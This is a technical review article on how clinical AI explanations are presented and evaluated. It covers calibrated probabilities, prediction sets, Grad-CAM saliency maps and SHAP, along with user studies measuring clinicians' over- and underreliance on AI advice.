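# Forms of explanation in clinical AI: probabilities, saliency maps, matched cases and generated text compared

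## What an explanation adds to an AI prediction and how its effect is measured

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems take data about a patient, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a health record, and return a prediction, usually a diagnosis or the risk of some event. Most systems that analyze images are neural networks, which learn from thousands of past cases and store the result as millions of numerical weights. Nobody can tell from looking at these weights why a patient's scan was classified as pneumonia. A doctor who receives only the word "pneumonia" has to decide how much to trust it. Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to give the doctor more information for that decision, such as a figure for the model's confidence, a heat map of the image, similar past cases or a written reason.

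Engineers have developed many explanation methods but tested few of them with the people who would use them. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging, with a median of ten clinicians per study. They excluded another 90 papers at the last stage of screening because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found the same gap in work on digestive diseases, where heat maps are common but studies rarely check whether clinicians understand them.

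### One photograph in four forms

Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a dark mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, rather than a nevus, an ordinary mole. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built four displays for this task.

The simplest display shows the clinician a diagnosis, such as "melanoma", and the model's confidence in it, such as 85%. This figure is meaningful only if the model is well calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred predictions made at 85% confidence, about 85 should be correct. The figure doesn't show what in the photograph led to the prediction.

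A saliency map is a heat map that marks the image regions that most influenced the prediction. Here the clinician sees the same photograph with a coloured overlay, perhaps bright along one edge of the mole and dark over the skin around it. The overlay doesn't show which feature of that edge mattered, which could be its colour, its outline or a hair lying across it.

With matched cases, the clinician sees photographs of other patients next to the new one. Xu and colleagues showed three from the training data, all with the label the model had just predicted, and made sure they included both lighter and darker skin. The display shows which moles the model treats as similar to the new one, and the clinician makes the comparison.

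Generated text is a reason written by a language model, for example that a mole's two halves do not match and its border is irregular. It is the form of explanation closest to what a colleague would give if asked why. In this experiment, a second model wrote the text after the diagnosis had been made. The researchers sent the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, OpenAI's general-purpose model for images and text, and asked it only to explain the diagnosis, which it did for both right and wrong diagnoses.

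### Faithful, plausible, correct

"A good explanation" is too loose a phrase to test. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Most later work uses this distinction.

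Suppose that the model has learned to associate melanoma with surgeons' ink, because doctors often mark a suspicious mole before they photograph it. A saliency map that highlights the ink is faithful because it shows what the model used, but any dermatologist would find it absurd. If a generated paragraph instead attributes the prediction to an irregular border, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and a dermatologist reading it has no way of noticing that the border had nothing to do with the prediction.

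*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) adds explanation correctness, which is how far the information in an explanation is clinically true of the patient. Suppose a model predicts melanoma because of ink in the image, but its written explanation cites an irregular border. The explanation is correct if the mole does have an irregular border, even though the model relied on the ink. If the border is smooth, the explanation is incorrect, even if a biopsy confirms melanoma. Advice correctness is separate and concerns only whether the prediction is right.

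Explanation correctness is fairly easy to measure. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists compare each explanation with its X-ray and score it from 1 to 7. Faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, cannot be measured this way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing it, because a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as erasing the regions that a saliency map marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

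An experiment can show that doctors decide better with an explanation, but this doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical heat map over the words of a text. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation implausible, distrust those predictions, and make better decisions. The map helps because its plausibility tracks the model's accuracy, even though it has nothing to do with how the model works.

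### Following advice too much and too little

Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong. For example, a doctor correctly judges a mole harmless, then sees the AI's prediction of "melanoma" and sends the patient for surgery. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when the doctor dismisses a correct prediction of "melanoma" and sends the patient home. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a doctor's rejection of an accurate AI diagnosis could lead to deaths.

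Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers define overreliance in more than one way. Suppose a doctor thinks the mole is melanoma, the AI agrees, and both are wrong. The older definition counts this as overreliance because the final decision matches wrong advice. A newer approach excludes the case, since the advice may have changed nothing, and includes only cases where either the doctor's first opinion or the advice was right, but not both. It measures how often doctors who were wrong switch to right advice, and how often doctors who were right reject wrong advice. The newer approach seems better for judging an explanation, but it requires a record of the doctor's first opinion. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants decided first, saw the advice, and could then revise their decision.

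### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies, in which clinicians judge prepared cases instead of treating patients. Researchers run the model on cases whose diagnosis is known from a biopsy or an expert panel, then select cases so that a fixed share of the predictions is wrong. They randomize which form of explanation each participant sees, or the order in which participants see the different forms. Finally, they compare the participants' answers with the known diagnoses, separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

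Researchers fix the share of wrong advice because a decent model makes few mistakes, and a small random sample of cases might contain none. In a melanoma task, Xu and colleagues gave every participant ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Kayser and colleagues set the accuracy at 70%, which they considered low enough to provide plenty of errors but high enough that the system would not seem useless.

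The most important feature of the design is that it reports accuracy separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong. An explanation that makes people agree with the AI more often, whatever the AI predicts, will raise accuracy when the advice is right. Because most of the advice is right, it will probably raise average accuracy too. The harm is visible only in the results for cases with wrong advice. Yet just six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes.

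Researchers also have to decide whether each person sees one form of explanation or all of them. In a between-participants design, which Xu and colleagues used, each person sees one form and researchers compare the groups. Seeing a heat map therefore can't affect how someone reacts to a written reason, but people differ a good deal in skill, so the groups must be large to average out the differences. In a within-participants design, each person sees every form, and researchers compare that person's results across forms. Kayser and colleagues used this design, showing each of 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions.

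Testing every participant in every condition requires far fewer people. With 30% of the advice wrong, 85 people produce about 510 judgements of wrong advice for each condition. The melanoma task had 623 participants but produced only about 310 for each form, if they split evenly over the four forms. The 510 judgements come from fewer people, however, so they carry less independent information than the same number from a larger group. Another drawback is carry-over, since a participant who notices an AI error in one block may distrust the AI in the next. Kayser and colleagues shuffled the order of the conditions, enforced three-minute breaks between them, and told participants that each block used a different AI model, although the same image classifier made all the predictions.

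To measure what an explanation adds, a study needs a condition in which participants see the AI's prediction without it. Otherwise, the prediction's effect may be attributed to the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a saliency map, and scored 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. Comparing only the first and last scores would suggest that the saliency map added six points. The gain over the prediction alone was 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, and some of it may come from looking at the scan again.

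The study also needs an arm without AI, because cases that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians who received wrong advice on chest X-rays were right about 25% of the time, and clinicians without AI also scored 25% on those cases. Without that comparison, the low score would look like drastic overreliance.

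Not every study has both an arm without AI and an arm with AI output but no explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports on clinicians who chose insulin doses without AI, with an AI dose alone, and with an AI dose plus an explanation. Kayser and colleagues had no arm without AI, so their experiment can show what an explanation adds to advice but not whether the advice itself helped. The output shown without an explanation also varies between studies. Participants in the Kayser study saw only the name of a finding, such as "Pneumonia", while the plainest display used by Xu and colleagues gave a diagnosis with a confidence figure. An explanation may look better when compared with a name alone than with a diagnosis and a confidence figure.

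### The net effect of advice

Once a study has reported right and wrong advice separately, a short formula puts the two halves together:

net effect = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Here p is the AI's accuracy, the share of cases on which its advice is right. The gain is the rise in people's accuracy on those cases, compared with working alone, and the loss is the fall in their accuracy on the rest. When the baseline is AI output without an explanation, the same formula gives the explanation's contribution. The formula is a weighted average. Applied to the gains and losses that Xu and colleagues measured in lay people, it reproduces their overall averages to within 0.2 percentage points.

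Two forms of explanation can have the same average effect even if one does more harm when the AI is wrong, so a study that reports only averages can miss the difference. In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time. With form A, people gain 10 percentage points when the advice is right and lose 10 when it is wrong, so the net effect is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points. With form B, they gain 15 and lose 30, so the net effect is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30, which is also 6 points.

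It is no draw for the patients. Among 1,000 of them, 200 receive wrong advice. Form A leads to 20 extra misdiagnoses in that group and form B to 60. Form B makes up for this with more correct diagnoses elsewhere, 120 against 80, but they go to different people. And the tie holds only at 80%:

| Accuracy of the AI | Form A (gain 10, loss 10) | Form B (gain 15, loss 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +8 points | +10.5 points |
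| 80% | +6 points | +6 points |
| 60% | +2 points | −3 points |

The advice does more harm than good once p falls below loss ÷ (gain + loss). This threshold is 50% for form A and about 67% for form B. At a hospital whose scanner or patients differ from those in the training data, p could fall below form B's threshold without anyone noticing.

The formula also gives every error the same weight, although a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy. If each misdiagnosis the AI causes counts three times as much as each one it prevents, form A still scores +2 points at 80%, but form B falls to −6.

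The researchers chose p, the share of cases in which the AI is right, so the average they report applies to their mix of cases. Readers can substitute a local system's accuracy, but the gain and loss may change too, since doctors who often see an AI fail will probably follow it less. The loss is also less certain than the gain, because when the AI is wrong in two of twelve cases, the gain is based on five times as many judgements.

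Some summary measures resemble the change in accuracy but measure something different. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) defines net benefit as the correction rate (the share of initially wrong diagnoses that physicians corrected after seeing the AI's advice) minus the misleading rate (the share of initially right diagnoses that they changed to wrong ones). If physicians start at 80% accuracy, correct 40% of their wrong diagnoses and change 10% of their right ones to wrong ones, their net benefit is 30 percentage points. But in every 100 diagnoses, they correct 8 of the 20 wrong ones and get 8 of the 80 right ones wrong, so their accuracy is still 80%.

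### Understanding, trust and reliance

Researchers also measure how well doctors understand a model, how much they trust it and how often they follow it, and these measures are easy to mistake for accuracy. A doctor may distrust a model because they understand it well, or routinely follow it without knowing how it works.

The strict test of whether people understand a model is whether they can predict its output. The researcher shows them a new case and the explanation, withholds the model's output, and asks what the model will decide. Kayser and colleagues regard success on unseen cases as the closest thing to proof that a model is transparent to its users, but they consider the test hard to apply in radiology, where predictions are highly nuanced. Many clinical studies ask participants to rate how clear the explanation was. These ratings measure how well participants feel they understand,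 which may differ from how well they actually do.

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is behaviour that they observe in people's decisions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the relationship between the two is not linear, because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A doctor with a full waiting room may accept advice that she would rate poorly on a questionnaire. More trust is also not always better. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* considers it desirable for an explanation of wrong advice to lower clinicians' trust.

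Some studies measure behaviour by how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure accounts for whether the advice was right, so a high rate of switching could reflect good judgement or obedience. Better judgements may also leave decisions unchanged. In a randomised vignette study by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, AI predictions of the risk of death made clinicians' prognoses more accurate but did not change their key decisions about palliative care referral and end-of-life planning.

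## The prediction alone, with a probability or confidence score

### A label persuades by itself

Doctors follow an AI's label, given without a confidence score, even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians, 105 in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious rare disease. According to the instructions, an AI had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to an experimental drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

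The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both groups, but they gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

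In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the other group, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero. The label probably made its own error harder to detect, because a physician who treats most of the "highly sensitive" patients sees most of them recover and has few untreated ones to compare them with.

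The setting was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had only the label and the outcomes to guide them, so deferring to the label was reasonable at first, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. It is also unclear how much the pattern depended on attributing the label to an AI. The team had earlier found the same pattern in lay people using labels that were not attributed to an AI, and physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow it more closely.

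AI output can also make clinicians more confident without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and their classification in 9.7%. Some of these changes may come from rereading the mammograms, since no one did a second reading without AI.

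### From raw scores to a probability

A confidence figure is supposed to show the doctor which labels deserve less trust. It starts as a set of raw scores, called logits, one for each possible diagnosis. These can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for diagnosis i. If a model gives a lesion scores of 3.0 for melanoma, 1.6 for nevus and 0.2 for benign keratosis, softmax turns them into about 76%, 19% and 5%. When there are only two outcomes, such as malignant and benign, one score is enough, and the sigmoid function converts it to a probability: p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)). A score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 1.39 becomes 80%.

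The calculation that produces these percentages does not take into account how often the model is right. It would also give a photograph of a shoe three percentages that add up to 100. Training rewards a network for assigning high probability to the correct diagnosis. Once the network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still improve its training score by making its probabilities more extreme. It makes more mistakes on new patients, but its probabilities stay extreme. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this overconfidence had worsened as networks became more accurate.

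Suppose a model gives each of 100 lesions an 80% probability of being malignant, and biopsies show that 65 of them are. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A doctor who takes the figure literally would expect 20 of the lesions to be benign, when 35 are.

Expected calibration error summarises such gaps over all of a model's predictions. Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right, and average the differences:

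ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose the model also made 300 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 93% were right. Its expected calibration error is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 2, or 5.25 points. Its confidence scores are off by 15 points on the doubtful lesions, where a doctor needs them most, even though the average error looks tolerable. A model can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If 10% of the lesions at a clinic are malignant, a model that gives every lesion a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones.

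The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before the softmax or sigmoid step. Engineers choose the T that makes the true diagnoses most probable on a set of cases the model did not train on. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 2.24, the score of 1.39 becomes 0.62 and the 80% becomes 65%, as it should. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

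*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that this simple method was often the most effective of those it tested. But a single value of T can correct only a general tendency toward over- or underconfidence. In the example above, T = 2.24 would also lower the 95% predictions to 79%, though they were already nearly right. A value fitted to one hospital's patients may also be wrong for another's.

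Some displays show a "confidence" score that is not the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people reading X-rays of joints saw an "AI confidence" score that the paper says was not such a probability. With language models, the score is often what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) collected such ratings, on a scale up to five, for photographs taken by patients. On 318 cases, the models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2. Their ratings correlated only weakly with how sure dermatologists were about the same cases (0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini). A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore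 miss many of the difficult ones.

### Confidence, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

A percentage on a clinician's screen may be the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in the current case, or its accuracy on similar past cases. Suppose a model is right about 90% of all moles but only 60% of moles on the soles of the feet, and it reports 95% confidence for a mole on a patient's sole. The 90% is the same for every patient, so it can't show which advice to doubt. The 95% is specific to this mole, but it comes from the network whose prediction is in question. The 60% comes from counting real results, though it depends on what counts as similar and on how many such cases there were.

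*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared the three in an experiment with 272 US adults from Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Participants used details such as age, job and education to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this non-medical task partly because it requires no expertise.

One group worked alone and four groups saw an AI's prediction in different forms. To estimate the AI's accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained a second model to sort cases into categories according to where the AI tended to fail, then displayed the share the AI had got right in each category. Every participant made 40 guesses. The AI was wrong on eight of these cases, which the researchers chose so that its confidence was misleadingly high on four and suitably low on the other four.

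| What participants saw | Correct answers | Odds of following wrong advice when the AI was confident | Odds of following wrong advice when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 (reference) | 1 (reference) |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.55 |

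Only the groups that saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than people working alone. Stating the overall accuracy had no significant effect on scores or on how often people followed wrong advice. When a prediction was wrong, people were less likely to follow it if the confidence or similar-case accuracy shown was low, and more likely if it was high. These effects roughly cancelled out over the eight wrong predictions, so the better scores came from following correct advice more often.

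Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, apply the experiment to physicians and argue for showing them the AI's accuracy on similar cases. According to the abstract, this information was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. But in the original results, people who saw it in those cases followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw only the prediction. They followed it less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

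The best argument for the local figure is that it might be low when the model's confidence is high, as with the mole on the sole. The experiment also couldn't test this, because Behzad and colleagues selected cases in which both figures were on the same side of 80%. Participants also learned after every guess whether they had been right, which doctors rarely do.

A study of clinicians gives some support to the finding about overall accuracy. In *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026) gave doctors training in general practice different information about an AI's performance before they used it to help diagnose skin lesions. The information did not affect how they changed their diagnoses or how accurate they were, though those who read that the AI performed well became more confident.

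The wording of an AI's accuracy may matter more than the number. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students played clinicians who classified tissue samples. Some read that the AI was 80% correct, some read that it was 20% wrong, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The warning about errors reduced how much of the AI's bias the students adopted.

### Seven probabilities or one

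A model that distinguishes several diseases can show a probability for each one or combine the probabilities into a single figure. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of these approaches. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries, and most were dermatologists, dermatology residents or general practitioners. They diagnosed images of pigmented lesions in batches of 28, four from each of seven categories, first unaided and then with one of four displays.

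Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probabilities for all seven diagnostic categories. It also rose when the percentages instead showed how often 511 human raters in an earlier study had chosen each diagnosis. It did not improve when participants saw a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or when they saw similar images with known diagnoses that the same network had retrieved.

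The failure of the single figure is only weak evidence against malignancy scores in general. Participants had to name one of seven categories, and "84% malignant" still left three to choose from. One figure might have been enough to decide whether to take a biopsy, but participants didn't make that decision in this part of the study.

The participants did use the percentages. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched more often if it gave its first choice a much higher percentage than their own diagnosis. Those who didn't switch had usually chosen the AI's second or third option. Experts who were confident in their first diagnosis gained nothing from the AI (−0.7 points), while experts who were unsure gained 13.4 points.

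The same responsiveness meant that wrong probabilities could mislead them. In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The median participant gained 9.5 points with the real probabilities and lost 6.3 with the rearranged ones. The rearranged probabilities affected people at every level of experience, including those with more than ten years of practice.

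The study had no arm that showed only the AI's top answer, which would be expected today. The network was right 77.7% of the time, averaged over the seven categories, so people who copied its top answer would have scored about as well as those who saw all the percentages. Later experiments, such as the four-way skin study by Xu and colleagues, keep the AI's answer the same in every arm and vary what is shown with it.

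### Showing clinicians that the model is unsure

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists that isolated the confidence display. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle, 100 times with AI and 100 times without. The AI display marked whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. Half the pharmacists also saw a histogram of the model's uncertainty. To produce it, the researchers ran the network 50 times on each image with random connections switched off and plotted the 50 probabilities. The histogram showed a narrow green peak when the runs agreed and a flat, multicoloured spread when they didn't.

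The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision. The no-AI column gives one figure for all wrong drugs and one for all correct drugs.

| Situation | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

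The evidence is thin for Lester and colleagues' conclusion that the histogram acted as a safeguard when the AI approved a wrong drug. Each pharmacist met that situation only twice, which makes 30 judgements per group, so 76.7% and 83.3% represent 23 and 25 judgements. The result for wrong rejections is somewhat firmer because it is based on 16 trials per pharmacist.

The histogram also led to more mistakes in the most common situation, where the bottle holds the correct drug and the AI approves it. Outside the experiment, almost every bottle would fit this description, because the model is right 98.46% of the time and the paper puts dispensing errors at 1.5% of prescriptions. For these bottles, the histogram cut correct decisions from 99.2% to 94.1%, or about five more needless rejections per hundred. Lester and colleagues consider that preferable to handing patients the wrong medicine, but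 the histogram did not reliably prevent that error.

It is not clear whether the histogram saved the pharmacists any work. Lester and colleagues report that pharmacists decided faster with it, except when the AI rejected a correct drug. But Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the pharmacists' eyes in the same trial and found that those who saw the histogram spent longer looking at the original images (*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*).

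An uncertainty score doesn't warn users about a wrong prediction when the score is low. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) showed five medical experts pictures of blood cells, each with a prediction and an uncertainty score. Some of the wrong predictions had high uncertainty and others had low uncertainty. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Since they always saw the score, the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

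Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured the effect of misplaced confidence on 184 lay people solving logic puzzles. A simulated AI offered an answer with high, medium or low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched the correctness of its answer, and by 2 when it didn't. Participants tended to accept wrong answers that came with high confidence, and mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI gave the right one with low confidence.

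The 20 points are a best case, though, because Fregosi and colleagues called a single answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. A model calibrated in the usual sense is still wrong in one in ten of the cases where its confidence is 90%.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set replaces the percentage with a short list of diagnoses, such as "melanoma or nevus". Conformal prediction, the method used to produce these sets, works with any classifier. In a simple version, engineers take cases with known diagnoses that were not used to train the model and record the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis in each. They then choose a cut-off that about 95% of these probabilities meet or exceed. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose probability is at or above the cut-off, so it may list one diagnosis for an easy case and four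 for a hard one.

If new patients resemble the earlier cases, about 95% of the prediction sets will contain the true diagnosis, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This rate is an average over many patients, and the chance may be much lower for a patient with a rare or atypical disease. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains an example set, {B, D}, as a 95% probability that the disease is B or D, which is easier to understand but may not hold for an individual patient.

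The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may take this as permission to use very small ones. With 20 cases and a 95% target, the cut-off is the lowest of the 20 probabilities. There is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that none of the 20 comes from the hardest tenth of cases. The prediction sets would then miss the true diagnosis in more than 10% of future patients, and the hospital would have no sign that its calibration set was unrepresentative.

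Conformal prediction sets can meet their coverage guarantee and still be hard to use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for cervical cell images with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably included the true class but often included unlikely classes too. Sets also don't show which of their classes is most probable, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that this leaves the best way to act on them undefined. A doctor given the set "melanoma or nevus" would act differently if the probabilities were 90% and 10% than if they were 50% each.

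One remedy is to show probabilities beside the set of possible outcomes. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a lung cancer prototype that does this. When the set contains both "will respond" and "will not respond", the paper advises doctors to conclude that the biomarkers don't settle whether the patient will respond, and to monitor the patient more closely or measure more biomarkers before changing the treatment.

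## Saliency maps and other displays of what weighed in the prediction

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Engineers developed saliency maps to show which part of an image a model used, which neither a percentage nor a prediction set does. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in medical imaging, comes from work on everyday photographs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (*Grad-CAM*, 2016) designed it for convolutional neural networks and demonstrated it on pictures of cats and dogs. It works on a trained network without retraining, which probably explains much of its popularity.

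A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or part of an object in the later ones, and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly that pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which represent the most meaningful patterns and still show where they appear.

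Suppose the network has diagnosed pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Grad-CAM starts from the raw score for pneumonia, before softmax turns it into a probability. For every square of every feature map, the software calculates a gradient, which is how fast the pneumonia score would rise if the number in that square rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

αₖ = (1 ÷ Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

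Here y is the raw score, Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of squares in the map. A pattern with a positive weight raises the score for pneumonia and a pattern with a negative weight lowers it. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results square by square, and replaces any negative total with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

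In a toy example, a network has two feature maps, each with 2 × 2 squares. The gradients on the first map are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The second map has a weight of −0.2.

| Square | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

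Finally, the software enlarges this small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, often from blue for low values to red for high ones. The enlargement blends neighbouring squares, which produces the smooth contours a doctor sees on the screen. At the centre of the toy image, where the four squares meet, the heat map shows their average, 0.375, although the network never computed a value for that point.

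### What the heat map leaves out

In the example, the top right square counted against pneumonia more than the top left square counted for it (−0.6 and 0.5). The heat map shows the top right square as zero, the same as a patch that had no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the picture, and their maps located objects less well without this step. That is sensible for finding a dog that sits beside a cat, but a doctor weighing a diagnosis also needs the evidence against it.

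A second map, for "no pneumonia", can show that evidence. If the network has a single score for pneumonia, this map uses the same gradients with their signs reversed, so the weights become −0.5 and 0.2. It shows 0.6 at the top right, 0.2 at the bottom left and zero elsewhere. A doctor who sees only the first map can't tell that these two squares affected the score.

The colours can also mislead, because displays usually rescale each heat map so that its highest value gets the brightest red. If every value in the example were ten times smaller, the picture would look the same. Bright red marks the area that counted most towards the prediction, but the prediction itself may still be weak.

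The grid is also coarse. The last feature maps had 14 × 14 squares in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues described. Many later networks end with 7 × 7 squares for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each square covers 32 × 32 pixels. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each of these squares is 5 cm across. A lung nodule is by definition no more than 3 cm across, so the map can't outline it. A red patch over the nodule will also cover ribs, blood vessels and healthy lung. A variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a much finer one, which restores details such as the stripes on a cat.

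Even a perfectly sharp map would show only which parts of the image influenced the prediction. The doctor has to supply the reason they mattered, as with the bright edge of the mole, and she will probably think first of the reason she would have used herself.

Counterfactual images are meant to show the reason as well, by showing how a picture would have to change for the model to reach a different diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment that randomised 118 people to counterfactual images or to one of two methods that mark important regions. The counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and those three measures don't show whether anyone would have made a better diagnosis.

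### SHAP: the counterpart for patient records

Many clinical models use age, laboratory results and past diagnoses rather than images. SHAP explains such a model's prediction by splitting it into a contribution from each factor. The contributions add up to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this patient. SHAP calculates them using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group of players earned together.

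Suppose a model predicts a 34% risk of sepsis for an 80-year-old with high blood lactate, and its average prediction is 10%. From lactate alone it would predict 22%, and from age alone 14%. Lactate's share of the extra 24 percentage points depends on which factor is added first. Lactate contributes 12 points if it is added first (from 10% to 22%) and 20 if it is added after age (from 14% to 34%). SHAP averages the two and gives lactate 16 points. The same calculation gives age 8 points, and 10 + 16 + 8 = 34.

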